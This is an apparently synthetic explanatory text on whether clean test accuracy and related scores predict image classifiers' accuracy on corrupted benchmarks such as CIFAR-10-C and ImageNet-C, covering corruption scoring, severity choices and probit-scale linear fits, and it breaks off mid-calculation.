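# Predicting Accuracy on Corrupted Images from Clean Test Scores

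## Clean test accuracy, corrupted images and the prediction problem

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or frog. Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its clean accuracy, which is the share of uncorrupted test images it classifies correctly. These images come from the same source as the training data but are held out of training. When cameras are in use, poor light, shaking, ice and compression degrade some images. Corrupted accuracy is the share of images the classifier gets right after such damage, averaged over the corruption types and strengths the tester has chosen.

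Someone choosing between several trained classifiers may have a clean test score for each but no labelled images from the conditions of use. Labelling may cost too much, or the camera may not be installed yet. Other numbers are available, such as accuracy on the training images or one of the many generalisation measures, which researchers compute from a trained model and its source data to predict how it will do on new data. The problem is to determine how well any of these numbers can substitute for the missing test.

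### Data splits and distribution shift

Much of the research on this problem uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the official split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images randomly selected from each class. ImageNet, the other common source, has larger photographs and, in its usual form, 1,000 classes.

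A classifier adjusts its internal parameters on the training set, so its score on those images partly reflects memorization. Developers therefore compare settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), on a separate validation set. The best setting's validation score is also slightly too high, because the best of fifty settings owes some of its lead to luck on those images. Developers save the test set for the final measurement, after they have chosen the settings. CIFAR-10 has no validation set, so researchers take one from the training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used 80% of those images for training and 20% for validation.

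Even on an untouched test set, measured accuracy is only an estimate. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a difference of 0.1 points between two models is little evidence that one is more accurate.

The estimate also relies on the assumption, from classical learning theory, that the data in later use has the same distribution as the training data. If p(x, y) is the probability of image x with label y in the training data, and q(x, y) is the same probability in later use, the assumption is that q equals p. Random selection makes this very nearly true of the CIFAR-10 test set, so papers often call clean evaluation "IID", for independent and identically distributed. A difference between q and p is called distribution shift.

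In covariate shift, the pictures change but the labels keep their meaning. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a shift in which q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) equals p(y | x). For example, fog makes grey, flat pictures more common, but a truck in fog is still labelled "truck". It would not be covariate shift if objects of a class absent from the training data began to appear, or if the operator redefined "truck" to include vans.

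Artificially damaged images may not satisfy the formal definition of covariate shift. Nakai and colleagues use "controlled covariate shift" as a working name and do not test whether p(y | x) stays fixed. They seem right to be cautious, because a strong enough blur can leave a picture that no observer could identify with confidence, and the label then describes what the picture showed before the damage.

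Whether foggy or blurred images are outside a model's training distribution also depends on the data it was trained on, so the same images can be a shift for one model but not for another. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the standard corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on images scraped from the web, since these collections already contain many blurred and compressed images.

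### The construction of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the benchmarks that most later work relies on. To make ImageNet-C, they applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The corruption types fall into four families, each with one extra type in addition to the main 15.

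| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate a physical or technical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can result from bit errors. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied the four extra types for validation, so that developers can tune a method against corruption using speckle noise or spatter and leave the main fifteen for the final test. They discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so.

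The extra corruption types bring the total to 19 and increase CIFAR-10-C from 750,000 images to 950,000. Papers differ in how many types they use. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on a training method that mixes altered copies of images, averages over 15, while *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tests on 19, so two figures for "accuracy on CIFAR-10-C" may be averages over different sets of images. Some papers report mean corruption error instead of accuracy, which divides a model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet.

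YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted version of the benchmark's original code, adds Gaussian noise by first dividing the pixel values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1. To each pixel's value in each colour channel, it adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the severity. It then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and multiplies by 255 again. The contrast function moves every pixel value towards the image's average, the JPEG function saves the image at low quality and reopens it, and the fog function overlays a new randomly generated cloud on each image.

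The same severity level differs in strength between the two benchmarks. From severity 1 to severity 5, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rises from 0.04 to 0.10 for CIFAR-size images and from 0.08 to 0.38 for ImageNet-size images. The strongest noise on the small images is therefore weaker than severity 2 on the large ones (0.12). This does not make the small images easier, because a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has less detail to lose. JPEG quality falls from 80 to 40 for CIFAR-size images and from 25 to 7 for ImageNet-size images.

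Small technical choices also affect the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise is also slightly compressed. Many of the corruptions use random numbers, so two people who run the same code can get different pictures. The ImageNet-C version in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, fixes the randomness so that everyone generates the same images.

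None of these operations changes the label, so an image of a frog keeps the label "frog" even at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released the CIFAR-10-C files as *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*. The files start with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and end with those at severity 5, and one label file serves every corruption type. Reusing the labels saves the work of labelling the corrupted images. Each corrupted image also has a clean original in the ordinary test set, so a difference between a model's clean and corrupted accuracy cannot come from a harder choice of subjects.

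The quantity of interest is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c, where f is the classifier, x is a clean image and y is its label. Because this is an average, a score on corruptions such as fog and blur does not show how a classifier would perform under the worst small change an attacker could design against it, which is the subject of research on adversarial examples.

CIFAR-10-P instead contains ordered sequences of frames, each starting from a clean test image. There are ten types of perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In most of them, each frame slightly alters the previous one, so the picture gradually brightens or slides sideways. In the two noise types, each frame adds fresh noise to the original image. The changes are small, and the standard score, flip probability, does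 not use the labels. It measures how often the classifier's answer changes between neighbouring frames or, for the noise types, between the clean frame and a noisy one.

A model can give stable answers that are wrong. Nakai and colleagues score CIFAR-10-P by accuracy instead of stability, which makes it comparable with CIFAR-10-C. But the frames in a sequence closely resemble each other, so they are not independent test images.

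### Agreement between training and test scores

The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus clean test accuracy. A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that gets 60% of both its training and test images right has no gap, but it is wrong on 40% of the test images. Nearly anyone would prefer a classifier that gets 100% of its training images and 95% of its test images right, even though its gap is five points.

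The extreme case is a program that answers "frog" for every image. Both CIFAR-10 sets contain equal numbers of each class, so the program scores exactly 10% on both the training and test images, with a gap of zero. Blur and snow do not change its answer, so its accuracy on corrupted images is also 10% and its flip probability is zero. It therefore gets the best possible score on every measure of agreement or stability.

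Clean test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap. If all the candidates classify every training image correctly, the gap is 100% minus the test accuracy, and the model with the smallest gap is also the most accurate. But if training accuracy varies between candidates, the model with the smallest gap may have learned little. Similarly, Nakai and colleagues point out that minimising the difference between training accuracy and corrupted accuracy can favour a model that does worse on both.

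### What it means to predict corrupted accuracy

"Predict" can refer to several tasks. A buyer choosing one classifier from a shortlist needs the order of the models under corruption, not their exact accuracies. An engineer whose contract requires 70% accuracy on corrupted images needs the level. Someone deciding whether a heated lens is worth its price needs the size of the drop (clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy). A method can predict one of these well and another badly, as the invented figures below illustrate.

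| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 74% | 22 points |
| B | 94% | 76% | 18 points |
| C | 91% | 70% | 21 points |
| D | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

In this example, ranking the models by clean accuracy gives almost the right order on corrupted images, with only A and B swapped. Clean accuracy alone does not determine the level of corrupted accuracy, since a clean score of 96% is not enough to predict a corrupted score of 74% rather than 50%. If a model's clean accuracy is known, an exact forecast of its corrupted accuracy also gives the exact drop, by subtraction. But ranking models by their drop can give a different order from ranking them by corrupted accuracy. C loses less accuracy than A, yet A is still more accurate on the corrupted images.

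Rank correlation measures how similar the order of the models is on two scores, from -1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the same order on both scores, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The four models make six pairs, of which five are in the same order and one (A and B) is in the opposite order, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks on the two scores, which is 0.8 here. Both measures depend only on order, so neither would change if every corrupted accuracy in the table fell by 30 points.

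R-squared measures how well a straight line predicts the level of corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy. It is calculated by dividing the line's sum of squared errors by the sum of squared errors from predicting the average corrupted accuracy for every model, then subtracting the result from 1. A value of 1 means that all the models lie on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average. For the four models, R-squared is about 0.92. Yet the line ranks A above B even though B is two points more accurate on corrupted images, so a buyer who relied on the line would choose the wrong model. When the line is fitted to the drop in accuracy instead, R-squared falls to about 0.49.

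A high R-squared is hard to use for two reasons. Fitting the line requires corrupted scores, which the person with the shortlist doesn't have, so the line has to come from other people's models and may not fit new ones. R-squared also depends on how much the models' corrupted accuracies vary. Suppose predictions typically miss by 2 points. If the corrupted accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, R-squared is 1 - 4/400, or 0.99. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, R-squared is 1 - 4/6.25, or 0.36, even though the errors are the same size. A shortlist of good models is likely to be closer to the second case.

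## Choosing the corrupted score to be predicted

Researchers score performance on corrupted images in at least five ways, all computed from the same results. Let E(c) be a model's error on corruption type c, averaged over the five severities, and E0 its error on clean images. B(c) and B0 are the corresponding errors for AlexNet, the baseline. "Mean" in the table is the mean over corruption types, usually 15.

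| Score | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average corrupted accuracy | 1 - mean of E(c) | Which model to use on images damaged in these ways, or whether a model reaches a required level |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | mean of E(c) / B(c) | How a new model ranks against published ImageNet-C results |
| Relative mCE | mean of (E(c) - E0) / (B(c) - B0) | Whether a new design loses less to corruption, apart from any gain on clean images |
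| Clean-to-corrupted drop | clean accuracy - average corrupted accuracy | How much to spend on keeping the damage out of the images |
| Train-to-corrupted gap | training accuracy - average corrupted accuracy | Whether a theory about training and test scores extends to corrupted images |

Papers usually multiply mCE and relative mCE by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on both. Lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the formula for relative mCE without brackets around the subtraction, but reproducing their values requires subtracting the clean error at each severity, as in the table.

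They divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Other baselines are possible. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the formula with an unspecified baseline, and if the baseline is always wrong, mCE is the average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the average error next to mCE and notes that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. Two mCE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same AlexNet error rates.

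Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts. That error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so a point of accuracy gained on brightness lowers mCE 1.6 times as much as a point gained on impulse noise. Relative mCE divides instead by the accuracy AlexNet loses to each corruption, 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, which raises the factor to almost four.

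### The gaps and the term they share

It is hard to think of a purchase that should depend on the train-to-corrupted gap. Two invented models show what can go wrong.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 86% |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 84% |
| Corrupted accuracy | 72% | 64% |
| Generalisation gap | 6 points | 2 points |
| Clean-to-corrupted drop | 22 points | 20 points |
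| Train-to-corrupted gap | 28 points | 22 points |

Model Q has the smaller value on all three differences, and it gets eight fewer corrupted images right in every hundred.

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it. Clean accuracy cancels out:

training - corrupted = (training - clean) + (clean - corrupted)

The train-to-corrupted gap is the generalisation gap plus the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, so it will tend to correlate with the generalisation gap even if the drop is unrelated to it. Suppose that, across a set of models, the generalisation gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, the drop has one of 4 points, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 5 points (the square root of 9 + 16), and its correlation with the generalisation gap is 3/5, or 0.6. A measure that tracked the generalisation gap perfectly but held no information about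 the drop would therefore have a correlation of 0.6 with the train-to-corrupted gap. If the drop had a standard deviation of only 1 point, that correlation would be 0.95.

The correlation is not guaranteed, because clean accuracy is subtracted in the generalisation gap and added in the drop. The gap and the drop can therefore move in opposite directions, and a strong enough negative relation would cancel the shared term.

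Nakai and colleagues use both targets in their tests of generalisation measures. They call the train-to-corrupted gap OODGenGap, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", and keep it because earlier studies looked at train-test gaps. They call the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy OODTestGap. A correlation with the drop is better evidence that a measure is related to corruption, because the drop isn't calculated from training accuracy.

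Like the generalisation gap, the train-to-corrupted gap is sensible to minimise if every candidate classifies all its training images correctly. Nakai and colleagues nearly meet this condition in their main model-selection test, which includes only models with a cross-entropy of at most 0.01 on the source data. Cross-entropy is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. When a model misclassifies an image, p is at most one half, so -ln(p) is at least 0.69. If the source data here are the training images, an average of 0.01 means that each model misclassifies at most 1.4% of them. Ranking two models by gap can then give a different order from ranking them by corrupted accuracy only if their corrupted accuracies are within 1.4 points of each other.

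### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared seven networks, all trained only on clean ImageNet images, to see whether image classifiers became more robust between AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015. The table below gives their figures for clean accuracy, mCE and relative mCE. Average corrupted accuracy and the drop are calculated from the errors they list for each corruption type, and are accurate to within half a point. "BN" is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales values inside the network during training.

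| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.1% | 35.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 17.9% | 40.3 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 26.2% | 42.8 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 33.1% | 36.7 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 29.8% | 42.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 74.2% | 35.5% | 38.7 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
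| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 37.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

As clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Relative mCE did not improve, and for the VGG networks it was more than 10% worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explains most of the gain on corrupted images, and that robustness "in itself has barely changed". Their conclusion is about these seven networks, and in the same paper ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reached a relative mCE of 80.1.

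The answer is yes by mCE and no by relative mCE. The two measures disagree most on impulse noise, where ResNet-50's relative error is 7% worse than AlexNet's even though it classifies about three times as many images correctly (23% against 8%). AlexNet's accuracy fell by 49 points on impulse noise, but it could not have fallen by more than 56.5, its accuracy on clean images. Any score based on the drop in accuracy favors weak models because they have less accuracy to lose.

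One could try to correct for clean accuracy by dividing corrupted accuracy by it, as *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) does. On that score ResNet-50 is clearly better, keeping 51% of its clean accuracy while AlexNet keeps 37%. But a ratio of errors is just as natural, and it favors AlexNet, because corruption multiplies AlexNet's errors by 1.8 and ResNet-50's by 2.6. There seems to be no neutral way to correct for clean accuracy. This hardly matters to someone who has to pick one of the seven networks, since ResNet-50 gets the most corrupted images right.

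For the same models and images, the choice of corrupted score can determine whether clean accuracy appears to predict robustness. Counting a low mCE as good, Kendall's tau between clean accuracy and mCE is 0.81 across the seven networks, with only two of the 21 pairs in the wrong order. Between clean accuracy and relative mCE, tau is -0.05, which is essentially no relation. Seven networks are a small sample, however.

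### Corruption types and families

All five scores average over corruption types, which can hide large differences between them. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy by type on ImageNet-C for CLIP and TDA. CLIP is a model trained on captioned web images that classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. TDA adjusts CLIP's answers during testing, using stored features from earlier test images. The paper's main experiments use the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, but the appendix with these results does not state the version or the corruption severity. The family means and the last row below are calculated from the paper's figures.

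| Family | CLIP, by type (%) | CLIP, mean | TDA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 13.0, shot 14.4, impulse 13.7 | 13.7 | 10.8 |
| Blur | defocus 24.1, glass 15.8, motion 25.0, zoom 26.6 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Weather | snow 32.6, frost 30.7, fog 37.0, brightness 55.0 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Digital | contrast 17.6, elastic 13.6, pixelation 33.0, JPEG 33.5 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| Equal weight per type | | 25.7 | 25.8 |
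| Equal weight per family | | 25.0 | 24.8 |

CLIP's average of 25.7% is a poor guide to its score under either Gaussian noise (13.0%) or changed brightness (55.0%). The averages for CLIP and TDA are almost equal, yet TDA is 3.4 points worse on Gaussian noise and 5.8 points better on pixelation. TDA's average is higher if each corruption type has equal weight, but CLIP's is higher if each corruption family does. These differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to justify choosing one method over the other, but the change in weighting would alter a ranking based on which method came first.

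The two ways of averaging can't differ by much on this benchmark. Noise has three corruption types and the other families have four each, so equal weight per family raises the share of noise from 20% to 25% and lowers each of the others from 26.7% to 25%. The two averages therefore always differ by one twentieth of the gap between accuracy on noise and mean accuracy on the other three families. For CLIP that gap is 15 points, so the averages differ by 0.75 points. The family boundaries are also a matter of convention. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* puts brightness in the digital family, which would make CLIP's family average 25.1%.

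Laugros and colleagues object to the equal weight per type for a different reason. They trained one network on images with one corruption and a second network on images with another, then measured how much more robust each became to the corruption it had not seen. Their overlapping score is 0 if neither kind of training helps with the other corruption and 1 if the two corruptions are the same. The noise types overlapped strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped significantly. Equal weighting therefore counts a model's robustness to one kind of noise three times.

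They then split the 15 corruption types into the eight that overlap most (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven. The scores are corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Network | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT (trained on added noise) | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

ANT gains 21 points over the standard network in the first group and 5 in the second. Over all 15 types it does better than AugMix, at about 64 against 65.5 (lower is better), but AugMix does better on the group that contains snow, fog and brightness. A buyer with an outdoor camera and a buyer with a noisy sensor could reasonably want different networks, and later sections return to weighting the corruption types by where the network will be used.

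Weighting each family equally does not fix this overlap, because it gives noise more weight. No reweighting can make up for a corruption that the benchmark lacks. Laugros and colleagues also tested two corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15: a uniform border over the edge of the image, and a uniform square that hides part of it. ANT and DeepAugment did worse on both than the standard ResNet-50.

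### Severity

The choice of severities can change the score more than the choice of model. *Mint* (2025) tested CLIP only at severity 5 and reports an average accuracy of 39.6% on ImageNet-C for the large version, ViT-L/14. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) reports 54.5% for the smaller ViT-B/32, but it used severity 3 and only three corruption types (Gaussian noise, motion blur and contrast). Both are accuracies "on ImageNet-C", so a reader who saw only the two numbers would conclude that the smaller model is more robust. The 25.7% from Huang and colleagues is low enough to suggest severity 5, but that is a guess.

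A tester might leave out severity 5 because the strongest corruptions can hide the object completely. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". Leaving out the top level raises average accuracy, and shrinks the drop from clean accuracy, for any model that does worst at that level. It can also change the order of the models, as it does for two more invented models.

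| Accuracy at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 | Mean of 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 85% | 80% | 72% | 60% | 43% | 68.0% | 74.3% |
| Model S | 88% | 84% | 75% | 58% | 30% | 67.0% | 76.3% |

Model R scores better than Model S when results are averaged over all five severities, but worse when they are averaged over only the first four. An mCE over four severities also has to be divided by AlexNet errors recomputed for those four, and it is not comparable with published values.

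Excluding severity 5 makes sense for images in which nothing of the object is left. A correct answer on these is luck or a guess from the background, and they add nearly the same number of errors to every model's total. But some corruptions do much less damage than others at severity 5. In *Mint*'s results for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10-C at that level, accuracy is 35.5% under Gaussian noise and 81.4% under changed brightness. Most of the brightened images are evidently still recognisable, and excluding the whole level removes them along with the ruined ones.

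In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the corruptions themselves. They tested three CLIP-based classifiers that reach each decision through a layer of named concepts, using four standard corruptions and six that imitate sensor faults. They used measures of image similarity to set the strengths so that severity 5 would clearly reduce accuracy but leave it above chance. Accuracy on ImageNet at severity 5 still ranged from 5–9% under Gaussian noise to 47–54% with patches of the image masked. On a set of bird photographs, the mildest corruption was different from the one on ImageNet and varied between classifiers. A single severity scale is therefore unlikely to be equally hard for all models and datasets.

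A more careful approach would exclude specific combinations of corruption type and severity, for example dropping Gaussian noise at severity 5 but keeping brightness at severity 5. The tester should choose which combinations to exclude before seeing any model's results, because with 75 to choose from, it is easy to find a subset that favours a particular model. An operator whose camera produces unreadable pictures still needs the score at severity 5, since the classifier will give an answer for those pictures too.

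## Fitting corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy

After choosing a corrupted score, a tester can plot it against clean accuracy for many models to see whether the points form a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) did this with more than 3,000 trained models. Earlier studies had found such lines mainly for common types of neural network and for re-collected test sets, which are new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals. The 2021 study added corrupted images, satellite photographs, wildlife cameras and tissue slides, along with older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. Later papers named the pattern "accuracy on the line" after the study's title.

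### The procedure

The method has six steps.

1. Train many models on the same source data, independently of each other, with different architectures, training set sizes, optimisation methods and random seeds.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the clean test images and on the corrupted ones.
3. Convert both accuracies to the probit scale.
4. Plot one point per model, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis, and fit a straight line.
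5. Read off the slope, R-squared and the residuals, which are the models' vertical distances from the line.
6. Add a confidence interval to each accuracy.

The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable falls below this value with probability a. An accuracy of 10% becomes -1.28, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% raises the probit by about as much as going from 50% to 64%.

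Accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold only over part of that range, while the probit scale is unbounded. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, Miller and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.98 in plain percentages and 1.00, after rounding, in probits. The similar logit scale, ln(a/(1 - a)) for accuracy a, fit equally well. For fog, the R-squared was 0.99 on all three scales.

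The seven ImageNet networks in the previous section are enough to try the procedure by hand. AlexNet's clean accuracy of 56.5% becomes 0.16 and its average corrupted accuracy of 21.1% becomes -0.80, while ResNet-50's 76.1% and 39.0% become 0.71 and -0.28. A least-squares line through all seven points is

probit of corrupted accuracy = -1.06 + 1.03 × probit of clean accuracy

with an R-squared of 0.88. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 lie above the line, and SqueezeNet, VGG-11 and VGG-19 lie below it. Seven points do not fix a slope well. The usual 95% interval for this one runs from about 0.6 to 1.5.

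The intervals in step 6 are for each model's accuracy. Miller and colleagues calculated theirs with the Clopper-Pearson method, which includes every true accuracy that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. For 9,500 correct answers out of 10,000, the interval is roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. A tester who pools the five severities has 50,000 corrupted images made from only 10,000 originals, so an interval calculated as if all 50,000 were independent would be too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for randomness in training. Each point in the study is normally a single trained model, and the same recipe with another random seed would give a somewhat different point.

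A positive residual means that a model does better on corrupted images than other models with the same clean accuracy, a property called effective robustness, which the next section covers. A positive residual is not always a good sign. Miller and colleagues describe a model that answers normally with probability p and otherwise guesses a class at random. As p falls, both accuracies fall towards chance along a line that is straight in plain percentages but curved on the probit scale. Suppose the original model gets 95% of clean images and 87.4% of foggy ones right, and lies on a probit-scale line with slope 0.84. If it guesses half the time on ten classes, it gets 52.5% and 48.7%. The line predicts only 42.8% in fog at that clean accuracy, so guessing has put the model six points above the line while making it less accurate on both clean and foggy images.

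### Models that share a line

The CIFAR-10 part of the study includes 1,895 trained models, ranging from ridge regression on raw pixels, a linear method, to deep convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Miller and colleagues also trained a ridge classifier, a random-features classifier (an older method that fits a linear rule to the output of random filters) and a ResNet with different learning rates, model sizes and penalties on large parameters. They saved the ResNet after each of its 350 passes through the training data and trained all three kinds of model on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images.

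None of these changes moved the models off the fitted line for fog, where R-squared stayed at 0.99. A half-trained ResNet had about the same accuracy in fog as any other model with the same clean accuracy, and more training data of the same kind moved a model up the line. This is the study's most useful result for someone choosing between settings of one network, because a setting that raises clean accuracy by a good margin will very probably raise accuracy in fog too.

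The fits were at least as tight for several shifts that don't damage the images. Across 1,060 models, R-squared was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2. Across 219 ImageNet models, it was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, a re-collected ImageNet test set. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, even though the score there was accuracy in the region of the world where each model did worst.

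### Slope and R-squared by corruption type

The table gives Miller and colleagues' fits on the probit scale, with the slope followed by R-squared in each cell. The second column covers their full range of CIFAR-10 models, including old methods, but only for the corruption types they plotted with that full range. The other two columns cover only neural networks, most with clean accuracies of about 80% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and about 60% to 80% on ImageNet.

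| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, all models | CIFAR-10-C, networks | ImageNet-C, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.29, 0.44 | 0.02, 0.00 | 1.83, 0.85 |
| Shot noise | – | 0.19, 0.07 | 1.82, 0.84 |
| Impulse noise | – | 0.31, 0.34 | 2.16, 0.86 |
| Speckle noise | – | 0.29, 0.17 | 1.72, 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.87 |
| Glass blur | – | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.72, 0.66 |
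| Motion blur | – | 0.75, 0.86 | 1.25, 0.87 |
| Zoom blur | – | 0.65, 0.74 | 1.05, 0.89 |
| Gaussian blur | – | 0.39, 0.47 | 1.16, 0.87 |
| Snow | 0.78, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.93 | 1.47, 0.88 |
| Frost | 0.69, 0.94 | 0.63, 0.74 | 1.28, 0.86 |
| Fog | 0.84, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.95 | 1.46, 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.96, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.99 | 1.15, 0.94 |
| Spatter | 0.78, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.90 | 1.37, 0.92 |
| Contrast | – | 0.84, 0.86 | 1.34, 0.74 |
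| Elastic transformation | 0.73, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Pixelation | – | 0.45, 0.38 | 1.45, 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | – | 0.36, 0.49 | 1.30, 0.89 |
| Saturation | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.97 | 1.29, 0.90 |

The paper's summary table lists an R-squared of 0.940 for brightness, from 519 models, whereas the plot of the full collection gives 1.00 after rounding. The paper does not explain the difference. Both values indicate a close fit, but they imply very different prediction errors for a single model.

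On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy under weather corruptions follows clean accuracy closely, but accuracy under noise corruptions barely does. Among the networks, clean accuracy did not help predict accuracy under Gaussian noise (R-squared of 0.00), even though accuracy under that noise ranged from roughly 30% to 60%. The R-squared of 0.44 for the full collection must come largely from the contrast between weak old methods and modern networks. The networks-only figure is more relevant to anyone choosing a model today, because they would be choosing among the networks.

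Glass blur, pixelation, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression also have R-squared values below 0.5. They all damage fine texture, and Laugros and colleagues found that they overlap with noise. This suggests that networks with the same clean accuracy differ in how much they rely on texture. Defocus and motion blur don't fit this explanation well, because they also remove fine detail but have R-squared values of 0.83 and 0.86. The large difference between defocus blur and Gaussian blur is odd, since the two look much alike.

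Noise has a higher R-squared on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, at about 0.85, and the lowest value for any corruption type on ImageNet-C is 0.66. The paper's main text describes every corruption as more linear on ImageNet-C, but the values in its appendix support this for only 13 of the 19 types. Brightness, contrast, elastic transformation, fog, saturation and snow have a higher R-squared on CIFAR-10-C. The appendix itself claims only that "many" corruptions behave more linearly on ImageNet-C.

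Miller and colleagues leave this difference to future research. A wider spread of ImageNet models does not seem to explain it. In probits, the ImageNet interval from 60% to 80% is 0.59 wide and the CIFAR-10 interval from 80% to 95% is 0.80 wide, so a trend should, if anything, have been easier to see among the CIFAR-10 networks. The two benchmarks do differ in image size and corruption strength.

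The slopes also differ, with all of them below 1 on CIFAR-10-C and most above 1 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, a gain in clean accuracy can therefore bring a larger gain on corrupted images. For example, if a hypothetical ImageNet model has 70% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under Gaussian noise, then at a slope of 1.83, another model with 75% clean accuracy should reach about 40% under the same noise.

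### Predicting the accuracy of a new model

Predicting corrupted accuracy requires the height of the line as well as its slope. A tester can get the height from one model whose clean and corrupted accuracies are known. The calculation below uses invented scores for this model, which has 90% clean accuracy and scores 80% in fog and 50% under Gaussian noise. It then uses the slopes for all models on CIFAR-10-C to predict the scores of a new model with 95% clean accuracy. In probits, the new model's clean accuracy is 1.645 - 1.282 = 0.363 higher than the first model's.

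| | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Known model's corrupted accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| The same in probits | 0.842 | 0.000 |
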